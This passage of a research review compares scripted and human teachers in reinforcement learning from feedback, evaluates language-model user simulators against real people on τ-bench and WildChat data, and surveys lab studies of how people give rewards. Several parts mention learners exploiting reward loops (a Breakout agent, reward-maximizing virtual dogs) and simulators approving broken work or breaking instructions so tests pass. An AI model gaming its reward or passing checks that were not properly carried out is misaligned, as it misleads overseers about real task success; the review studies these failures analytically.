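| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, scores were almost the same whether the labels came from the crowd or the script. With TD3BC, the crowd's labels produced a score 23 points lower than the scripted labels did under one reward model and 8 points higher under the other. The size of the gap therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the people. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the transformer suits human labels because it picks out key events, as people do. Each result comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

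Agents trained on the crowd's labels scored higher in all five Atari games tested, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. The large differences were in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171), where human teachers had done badly in the earlier experiments. The poor results with human teachers in 2017 and 2018 were therefore not inherent to those games.

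To improve the quality of the crowd's labels, Yuan and colleagues gave workers instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. They also checked the workers' answers against a small set of expert labels and discarded those that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The comparison is therefore between a script and people whose answers had already passed a test of agreement with the researchers.

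### Recent comparisons

Kharyal and colleagues' 2026 study uses ratings instead of comparisons. Their algorithm, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their ratings. If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. R4 uses only the order of the classes, so it works without information about where a person draws the line between "good" and "very good".

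Seven of the eight participants listed expertise in AI or another area of computing. Each participant rated clips of one or both of two simulated robots, Hopper and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target). The researchers trained each reward model on 100 ratings from one participant.

The human ratings differed from simulated ones. Participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 classes, and some used a class for just one clip. A simulated teacher gives clips with similar total rewards the same or neighbouring ratings, but people often rated such clips differently. Even so, agents trained on human ratings in Reacher did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues don't show this comparison for Hopper.

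The mathematical analysis of R4 suggests why messy ratings need not do much harm. From noisy ratings, R4 learns the average rating each clip would receive, so it can still rank the clips correctly if better clips get higher ratings on average, however much individual ratings vary. It fails if people's errors consistently favour worse clips.

R4 also kept its advantage over an older rating-based algorithm when people replaced the simulated teacher. With human ratings, the average final reward on Hopper was 1,410 for R4 and 724 for the older method. Two other studies found that an advantage seen in simulation held with people. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that limits its queries to the agent's recent behaviour, and it beat PEBBLE with both scripted and human answers. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison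 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) predicted from simulation that people would make fewer mistakes comparing groups of similar clips than comparing single clips, because errors in judging individual clips partly cancel out. A user study confirmed the prediction.

These three results support using simulation to choose between methods, at least as a first step. But in each case the developers tested their own method, and a method that worked only in simulation would be less likely to be published.

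### Why the gap is often small

In these studies, people sometimes do better than programs as teachers, and large losses from human teaching tend to be confined to particular games or algorithms. The small drop in *Video-Based Optimal Transport* fits this pattern. The studies therefore do not show that human teachers are generally much worse than programs.

But the conditions were favourable. In the 2017 experiments, the guide for Hopper was close to a reward function in plain English, and contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Kharyal and colleagues' participants read descriptions of good and bad behaviour, practised for as long as they liked, and could replay or skip clips, all in a session of about an hour. These studies test whether people can pass on a goal that someone has just explained to them, which is easier than working out and expressing a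 goal of their own.

Most of the tasks were also easy to judge by eye. A viewer can see within a couple of seconds whether a robot is moving to the right. Qbert may be harder to judge from short clips, and in Montezuma's Revenge a clip often contains nothing that affects the score.

Cederborg et al., Yuan et al. and Kharyal et al. also collected judgements of recorded behaviour and trained the agents afterwards, so teacher and learner never interacted. This makes the comparison fair, because every teacher judges the same material. But it leaves out how people change when they watch a learner respond to them, for example by losing patience or raising their standards.

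### The environment's reward as a yardstick

Nearly all these comparisons measure success by the reward built into the game or simulator. The oracle computes its answers from that same reward, so it has an advantage whenever people value something else.

Hu and colleagues give an example from Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot should run forward and is rewarded only for forward speed. Given a choice between a robot standing still and one lying on its back but still sliding forward, the scripted teacher picks the second. A person who wants the robot to run would usually pick the first, which counts as an error if speed is the only measure. When the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves, the robot moved more naturally, whereas the agent trained on scripted answers was more aggressive and sometimes rolled over.

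The contractors who rewarded hitting the ball in Breakout are a similar case. The 2017 guide for that game described good play to raters as hitting the ball, breaking blocks and not letting the ball fall. If the 2018 contractors had similar instructions, it was reasonable for them to reward hits. The agent's low score would then reflect a mismatch between the instructions and the game's scoring, not bad teaching by the contractors.

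Feedback from people can also raise the score when their aims differ from the programmed reward, as the preference for an upright robot did on Ant. A small gap between the scores from human and programmed feedback therefore doesn't prove that people conveyed the reward accurately, because helpful shaping may have made up for their mistakes.

Sometimes researchers change the reward to make the comparison fairer. The robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used normally penalise large forces at the joints. People cannot see these forces in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. This was sensible for testing the algorithm, but it also removed one way human teachers could fall short. Someone training a real robot might care about wear on the motors and be unable to see that either.

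The same uncertainty affects the finding that people gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that human ratings capture preferences that the reward omits, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Showing people the same clips twice would help separate the two explanations, since differences caused by preferences should reappear in the second set of ratings.

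Measuring whether the agent completes the task can avoid some of these problems. Yuan and colleagues measured task success in three simulated driving tasks, where a good reward has to balance many considerations. Agents trained on their handwritten reward, which combined eight factors, succeeded 70% of the time on average. Agents trained on scripted labels succeeded 63% of the time, and those trained on crowd labels 71%. The agents trained on human labels also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

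Some goals have no built-in measure of success. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and offered videos as evidence that it had learned. This test is closer to the purpose of human feedback, which is to teach things that nobody knows how to write as a reward. But the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the videos cannot show whether other people could have taught the robot equally well.

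## Language models playing users, tested against people

In robotics and games, a simulated teacher only has to judge what an agent does. A chat assistant also needs someone to talk to, so developers often have a second language model play the user. This user simulator writes the user's messages and can also rate the assistant when the conversation is over. Developers use simulators to compare assistants and to train them.

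### How a user simulator works

Most user simulators are ordinary assistant models prompted to act as users. The prompt contains a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the conversation so far. Sometimes it adds a persona, such as an impatient person who wants short answers. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt from earlier research with instructions to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. The model sends a stop signal when it judges that the assistant has met the goal or cannot help any further.

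Developers have trained these models to be helpful, and a prompt does not fully suppress the habit, so a better assistant can be a worse simulator of users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) had simulated users ask an assistant a quiz question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, stopped acting as the user and tried to answer in 61% of cases, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in 20%.

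Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on real users' messages from about 344,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The model learned to predict each user message, and when the user would stop, from the conversation so far and a one-line summary of what the user wanted. The summaries let researchers steer the simulator towards a task, but the researchers kept them vague so that it wouldn't simply repeat the details.

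A program that detects AI-written text rated UserLM's messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM was also far better at recognising when a real user had ended the conversation.

The researchers then used both kinds of simulator to test GPT-4o as an assistant on maths problems and short Python programs. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people took part in this experiment, so it cannot show which figure is closer to the assistant's score with real users. UserLM also left out more of the information the assistant needed and often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. The assistant may have scored lower because UserLM behaved more like a real user, or because it distorted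 the tasks.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, provided the missing comparison between simulated users and people. They used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. In each task, a customer makes a request, such as changing a booking, and the agent has to handle it using the company's database and following its policies. A program then checks whether the final state of the database is correct. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to 31 simulators and to 451 people in the United States, who together covered each of 165 tasks three times. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

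To compare the simulators, they created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of these describe how the user behaves, and each combines several measures, such as the share of messages that are polite. For every measure,

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, for a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity of about 7.

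The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured how far apart the two rates were at each level, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. An average difference of 0.12 gives a score of 88. The sixth score converts the average difference between the ratings that simulators and people gave in a survey after each conversation in the same way.

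The best simulator, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another.

| Component | What it covers | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, variety, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging, certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
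| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Some style measures, such as how often a user types a dash, probably have little effect on whether an agent succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its outcome score was as high as people's. A simulator can therefore sound quite unlike a person and still give about the right success rate.

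### An easier customer

Simulators were wordier and more uniformly polite than people, and they gave more information at once. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only those, and said more only when the agent asked. GPT-4o, simulating the user, replied in full sentences and volunteered that it had forgotten the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

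When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to accuse the agent or repeat a blunt "Wrong reservation", whereas simulators tended to apologise and suggest something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%. These figures come from matching words and phrases in all of a user's messages, so they do not isolate responses to a particular mistake.

Such customers are easier to serve. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four models specially trained to imitate people, including UserLM, than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and its index score was only 62.0. This suggests that a lower success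 rate for the assistant need not mean the simulated user is more realistic.

Simulators also tended to rate the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's own check often did not match participants' judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and only partly successful or unsuccessful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The finding that simulators inflate success rates is therefore based on the check's standard rather than on participants' judgments.

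Newer models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, about the same as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 62.1. A more detailed prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues told the model to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but hedged twice as often as people and showed no more emotion than before. The researchers tested only this prompt, in a small trial of 50 tasks, and do not take the result as proof that prompting cannot work.

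### Participants with assigned goals

The people in this study were acting too. None of them had a flight to change, and the researchers paid each of them to play a role and pursue a given goal. The researchers also used a language model to screen the conversations, and discarded those in which the participant had not played the role well enough or had answered the survey carelessly. This check would probably have removed participants who lost interest halfway through, as real customers may. The study therefore doesn't measure how ordinary users differ from these recruits.

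*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between real customers and the language-model sales agent of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

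The simulated messages averaged 0.09 points too high for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too high for those who did not. Those who did not pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the overall bias shrank by four-fifths. The difference between the two groups hardly changed, because the simulator now made buyers seem too reluctant.

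Chen's conclusion that prompting cannot solve the problem does not follow from the results. The simulator's input did not reveal who would eventually pay, whereas a real customer's next message partly reflects a decision already forming. Even a perfect simulator would therefore make non-buyers seem too keen and buyers too reluctant. The overall lean towards buying is better evidence of a flaw, since a perfect simulator would be right on average, but the new prompt mostly removed that lean. The experiment also tested only predictions of single messages, so it does not show how much a sales agent's results would drop with real customers.

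### Training an assistant against a simulated user

An unrealistic simulator can do more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant adapts to it. Suh and colleagues measured this in May 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), each against a different simulator. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same two language models scored every training conversation, so any difference between the trained assistants had to come from how the simulated user behaved.

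One simulator was a role-playing model with a prompt like the one described above. A second also role-played, but began each conversation with a real user's opening message. A third added randomly chosen personas to this setup, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The researchers made the last one much like UserLM, by fine-tuning the model on WildChat users' messages.

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants, who each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant exchanged at least five messages with two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better reply each time. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, 1,024 conversations with real users that they had kept out of the training data. On WildBench, an assistant writes only the final reply, and language models check it against a list of about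 11 requirements. In both tests a tie counts as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no improvement over the untrained assistant.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | not tested | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | not tested | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

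When tested with people, the assistant trained against the role-playing model showed no improvement that the study could detect. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned model showed a clear improvement and beat the role-play-trained one in 57.3% of direct comparisons.

WildBench ranked the assistants in the same order as people did but showed larger gains. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over an even score was 18.4 points on WildBench and 8.1 points with people. Role-play training also produced a small, statistically clear gain on WildBench that people did not notice. The tasks were different, so automated judging may not be the cause of the larger gains. On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding. The participants did only writing tasks, so the 58.1% may overstate the benefit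 for an assistant also used for maths and code.

### Why the gains disappeared

Much of what the assistant learned by training against the role-playing model applied only to that model. In conversations with that model, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The gain over the untrained assistant was only 12 points when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, and it disappeared with people.

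Suh and colleagues explain this as a distribution shift, meaning that an assistant's conversations with real users differ from those it was trained on. A model playing a user responds predictably, so the assistant is trained on a narrow range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, which creates situations that its training didn't cover. If a poor reply then provokes another difficult message, the problem should get worse as the conversation continues.

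A test of this prediction compared two assistants, one trained on the fine-tuned simulator and the other on a role-playing simulator that used real opening messages. The gap between them widened with each turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator did. In the human study, the advantage of training on the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow, but there were too few judgements at each turn to be sure.

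Making the role-player more realistic recovered part of the difference, mainly through the use of real opening messages. On WildBench, the assistant trained with them won 55.2% of comparisons with the one trained on pure role play. Adding personas produced an assistant that won 51.0% against the version without them, which is within the margin of error.

Larger simulators helped only if they had learned from people. When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model with a newer one of 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant had a win rate of 63.3% over the untrained assistant, not significantly higher than the 61.3% above. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 67.9% at seven billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion.

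This benefit may not require simulation. The researchers trained another assistant without a simulator. It wrote single replies within logged WildChat conversations, and the same language models scored those replies. This assistant beat every assistant trained on role play and tied with the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench gives this method an advantage because it also asks for one reply to a real conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did slightly better. Nobody tested the simulator-free assistant with people.

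The assistants in these experiments were all small, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. A much stronger assistant might already cope with vague and irritable users, and so gain less from practising with them. The participants were recruits who chose from a list of topics. They had more freedom than those in the τ-bench study, but they had to continue for five turns even if the assistant became tiresome.

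### How much of real behaviour simulators cover

Even a simulator whose messages all look natural may imitate only one kind of user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how well 24 simulators reproduce the variety of real users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the real users' goals. A language model described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

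The main measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of users are spread across the groups in the same way. For coding, the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, whereas two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028. The gap was wider for writing, where the best simulator, UserLM, scored 0.411 and real users scored 0.020. UserLM had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini failed to reproduce terse, commanding users and produced too many enthusiastic ones who said thank you.

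Unlike the τ-bench participants, WildChat's users had their own reasons for using a chatbot. But they were talking to older ChatGPT models, while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5, a newer and more capable model. Real users might also have complained less and said thank you more if they had received better answers. Part of the measured gap between simulated and real users may therefore come from the difference in assistants, which does not affect the comparison between two sets of real users.

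Mehri and colleagues reduced the gap between simulated and real users by mixing simulators. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding score to 0.226. For writing, mixing UserLM with either of them lowered the score to 0.401. Both reductions were small compared with the gap itself. Mixing two similar simulators did not help, and many of the 24 behaved much like one another. Agreement between several simulators is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all differ from real users in the same ways.

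The results also conflict with the τ-bench ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best simulator on coding but ranked near the bottom on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate users, had the lowest τ-bench index of all 31 simulators, at 46.9, but almost matched Gemini on coding. How realistic a simulator is depends on the task and on what researchers choose to measure.

### Can better simulators close the gap?

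Suh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that more realistic simulators can produce assistants people prefer, because people preferred the assistant trained on the more realistic simulator. More recently, *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested on each of nine unfamiliar user models, but those nine were also simulators. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, tests with unfamiliar simulators identified the assistant that people preferred, but also showed a 12-point gain where people saw none.

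Simulators may be improving as judges too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on maths or a document and then rated it. Ratings from the specially trained simulators tracked the human ratings more closely than those from models that were only prompted.

A simulator that seems more human is not necessarily a better test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user had broken its own instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs, so an agent can pass a test that was not carried out properly. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. The measures from the τ-bench study detected none of them, and three other sets of measures detected five or six.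 The team's own new measures detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence because the team also chose the faults. When they compared six simulators using 351 real sessions, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users.

Simulators may also imitate some users better than others. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research on τ-bench's shopping tasks that found simulators more faithful to some demographic and dialect groups than to others. A simulator could therefore become more realistic on average while still representing some people's experience as poorly as before.

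The successful simulators depend on records of real conversations, which a company does not have for a new kind of product. Using records from another setting is risky, as UserLM's mistakes in customer service suggest. Records also go out of date when the assistant changes, because users respond to it differently. Suh and colleagues recognise that a simulator may become unrealistic as the assistant it trains changes, and suggest retraining it on fresh conversations with people. That would require some of the data collection that simulation is meant to avoid.

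Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers compare many agents using simulators, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same. This would catch agents that succeed only with cooperative simulated users. If the people are again recruits with assigned goals, it would still miss customers who give up and leave.

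## Laboratory studies of non-expert teachers, fatigue and changing aims

Teachers, like customers who walk away, are hard to simulate partly because they react to the system in front of them. In several of the comparisons with scripted teachers, participants only judged recordings, but someone teaching a system that responds will also try to steer it, encourage it and keep up with its progress. Laboratory studies of this behaviour, mostly using small games and short sessions, have found that people depart from the algorithms' assumptions in consistent ways, so collecting more feedback of the same kind does not remove the error.

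### Rewards as guidance and encouragement

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by trial and error from rewards between −1 and +1, which participants could send with the mouse at any moment. They could attach a reward to the whole scene or to one object, such as a bowl, but could not tell Sophie what to do. They taught for as long as they felt necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone. All but one succeeded. The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not complete novices.

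A reinforcement learner credits a reward to what it has just done, so the instructions described the messages as feedback. Many participants instead used them to show Sophie what to do next. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object were for the one Sophie had last used. The clearest cases were rewards for an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. No step in the recipe ends with an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, so the reward could only mean "use this". Fifteen participants gave such rewards, and the algorithm counted them as praise for Sophie's previous action.

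Participants also gave more praise than criticism, with an average of 69.8% of their rewards being positive. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so the robot's progress does not explain the habit. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to motivate Sophie, or that they stopped criticising because it produced no visible reaction. In either case, a learner that treats the rewards as accurate may overrate mediocre behaviour.

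Finally, people changed how they taught as they worked out how Sophie learned. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline as people got used to the task. Participants explained that they had realised their feedback was helping. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects because it seemed to make no difference, and the algorithm did in fact ignore the object. Standard algorithms assume that the source of rewards stays the same, and they benefit most from early rewards, which these teachers gave more sparingly. Some analyses cover only 13 people because a software error interrupted four sessions.

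### Why praise can trap an agent in a loop

A reinforcement learner tries to maximize its total reward, but people may use rewards to comment on individual actions, so that praise means "that was the right move". This difference can matter a great deal when the learner has to learn a sequence of actions, though it does not matter when there is only one action to learn.

Suppose a dog has to follow a path around a flower garden to a house four steps away. Its owner gives +0.5 for each correct step along the path, +1 for entering the house, −0.5 for each step in the garden and +0.5 for stepping back onto the path. Going straight home earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and then the rewards stop. But after three steps along the path, the dog can cut back through the garden to its starting point. This lap earns four praises and two scoldings, or 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the dog can repeat it. If the dog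 maximizes its total reward and cares enough about future rewards, it will keep circling, whereas it would go home if it understood praise as a comment on its behavior.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would create such a loop. In an online study, 39 participants watched 24 virtual dogs take a single step each and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The sum of a person's responses to the six steps of the lap was positive for 36 of the 39 participants and averaged +1.20. Participants believed that dogs take future rewards into account, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

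Seventeen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even one that led away from the house, so the dog could earn rewards just by walking back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that suited a dog that tries to maximize its rewards.

Having people judge isolated steps may have exaggerated the problem, because they never saw the dog run in circles. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the lap on day eight. Even then, 24 of the 37 gave feedback that added up to a positive total for the lap.

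*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) replaced the script with dogs that learned. Some maximized reward, and others treated each response as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. Each of 180 people trained one dog for ten simulated days of at most ten steps. Both kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence regularly entered the house. The reward-maximizing dogs stayed outside and kept receiving praise, and their teachers did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. The same pattern appeared with 180 more people whose dogs never explored at random, and with another 180 who taught a virtual child.

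A simulated teacher that punished wrong turns and gave reward only at the front door eventually taught all the reward-maximizing dogs, so the task was not too hard for them. A developer who tested only with that teacher would therefore have approved algorithms that people could not use successfully. The fault would not have appeared as a high error rate, because people can judge every step correctly and still create a loop. The Breakout agent that benefited from dropping the ball was in a similar loop.

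One way to avoid loops is to ignore future feedback. TAMER, an algorithm from 2009, predicts how a person would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating.

### Praise that turns into criticism

TAMER still assumes that a person would rate the same action the same way throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that the rating depends on how the learner has been behaving. The researchers asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green squares, "alright" dogs took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. They told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples. The dog then behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third round every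 dog took the detour. The table gives the feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | What the detour represents | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | A decline | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people whose dog had been bad and criticism from the rest. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

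A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start in s. The difference measures how much better the action is than what the agent normally does.

Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. For a dog that always walks through the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, so a teacher praises it. Once the dog has learned the shortest permitted route, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, so the teacher criticises it. The shortest permitted route now has an advantage of zero, so a teacher who follows the formula stops commenting on it.

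The results only partly fit this model. A dog that had always taken the detour should have received roughly neutral feedback, but it received clear criticism. Participants apparently also compared the dog's route with the one they wanted. Different people trained each kind of dog, so the experiment does not show one teacher's feedback changing as a learner improves. The results do fit the remark by one of Huang and colleagues' participants about growing less tolerant of errors.

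MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Praise of any size makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. TAMER instead learns to predict the size of the rating, which can backfire when a teacher becomes less generous. In one demonstration, they gave a robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still and received a single reward. Because this reward was smaller than the earlier burst, it lowered the rating that TAMER predicted for staying still, and the robot moved off.

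COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the experiment tested the algorithm without showing how well novices could use it. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally even when feedback follows the advantage function. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

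### How to recognise fatigue

A drop in feedback does not prove that teachers are tired, because they may comment less as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues make this point about earlier studies in which feedback tapered off. Each of the other usual signs of fatigue could also have a different cause.

| Measure | Expected effect of fatigue | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate: the share of actions that receive a response | Falls | The learner makes fewer mistakes, or the teacher is weaning it off praise |
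| Delay: the time before a response | Grows | The remaining decisions are harder |
| Consistency: the same rating for the same behaviour | Falls | The teacher's standard or goal has changed |
| Dropout: the point at which the teacher stops | Comes sooner | The teacher is satisfied, bored or convinced that the learner will not improve |

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by having a trained agent make an obvious error. A teacher who had run out of things to correct should respond at once, whereas a tired or bored one may miss it. Researchers could then tell fatigue from boredom by offering a rest, which should help a tired teacher more, or a new task of equal difficulty, which should help a bored one more.

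The 2015 dog-training study offers indirect evidence of weaning. Rewards for correct steps shrank between day three and day eight, and Ho and colleagues conclude that some teachers were gradually withdrawing them. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because participants' daily estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its programmed performance. They could still have been tired, though. Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as the session went on, so the direction of change depends on the task.

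### How long people keep teaching

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared how long people would give two kinds of advice. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent solve Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task. Ten approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and the other ten told the car which way to accelerate next. The researchers explained the solution beforehand, and students had about half a second to respond at each step.

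Students who gave directions continued for more than twice as many steps as the other group and responded to almost twice the share of steps. Their advice was also about twice as accurate. Most students in both groups were content with how much time they had spent.

At the usual limit of 0.05, the differences in the number of steps (p = 0.037) and in accuracy (p < 0.001) are significant, but the difference in response rate (p = 0.11) is not. The researchers counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, citing the small sample, and that threshold is exactly the p-value of one of their own results.

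The accuracy gap may also reflect timing more than understanding. The best direction in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one moment to the next, so a direction that arrives late is probably still right. But an untrained car often changes its action, so a late "no" may apply to an action that deserved a "yes".

The experiment also does not show that giving directions is less tiring. Students could stop either when they thought the car had learned or when they had had enough, and Bignold and colleagues did not count these separately. Many of the students' last responses came in positions that the car reaches only once it is driving well, which suggests that at least some students stopped because they thought it had learned. Directions also took effect immediately, which may have made them more satisfying to give.

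*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) describes a much larger experiment on motivation. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 volunteers aged 6 to 72 used key presses to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. Some saw only their own agent's performance, while others also saw the scores and ranks of the people training alongside them, usually family or friends.

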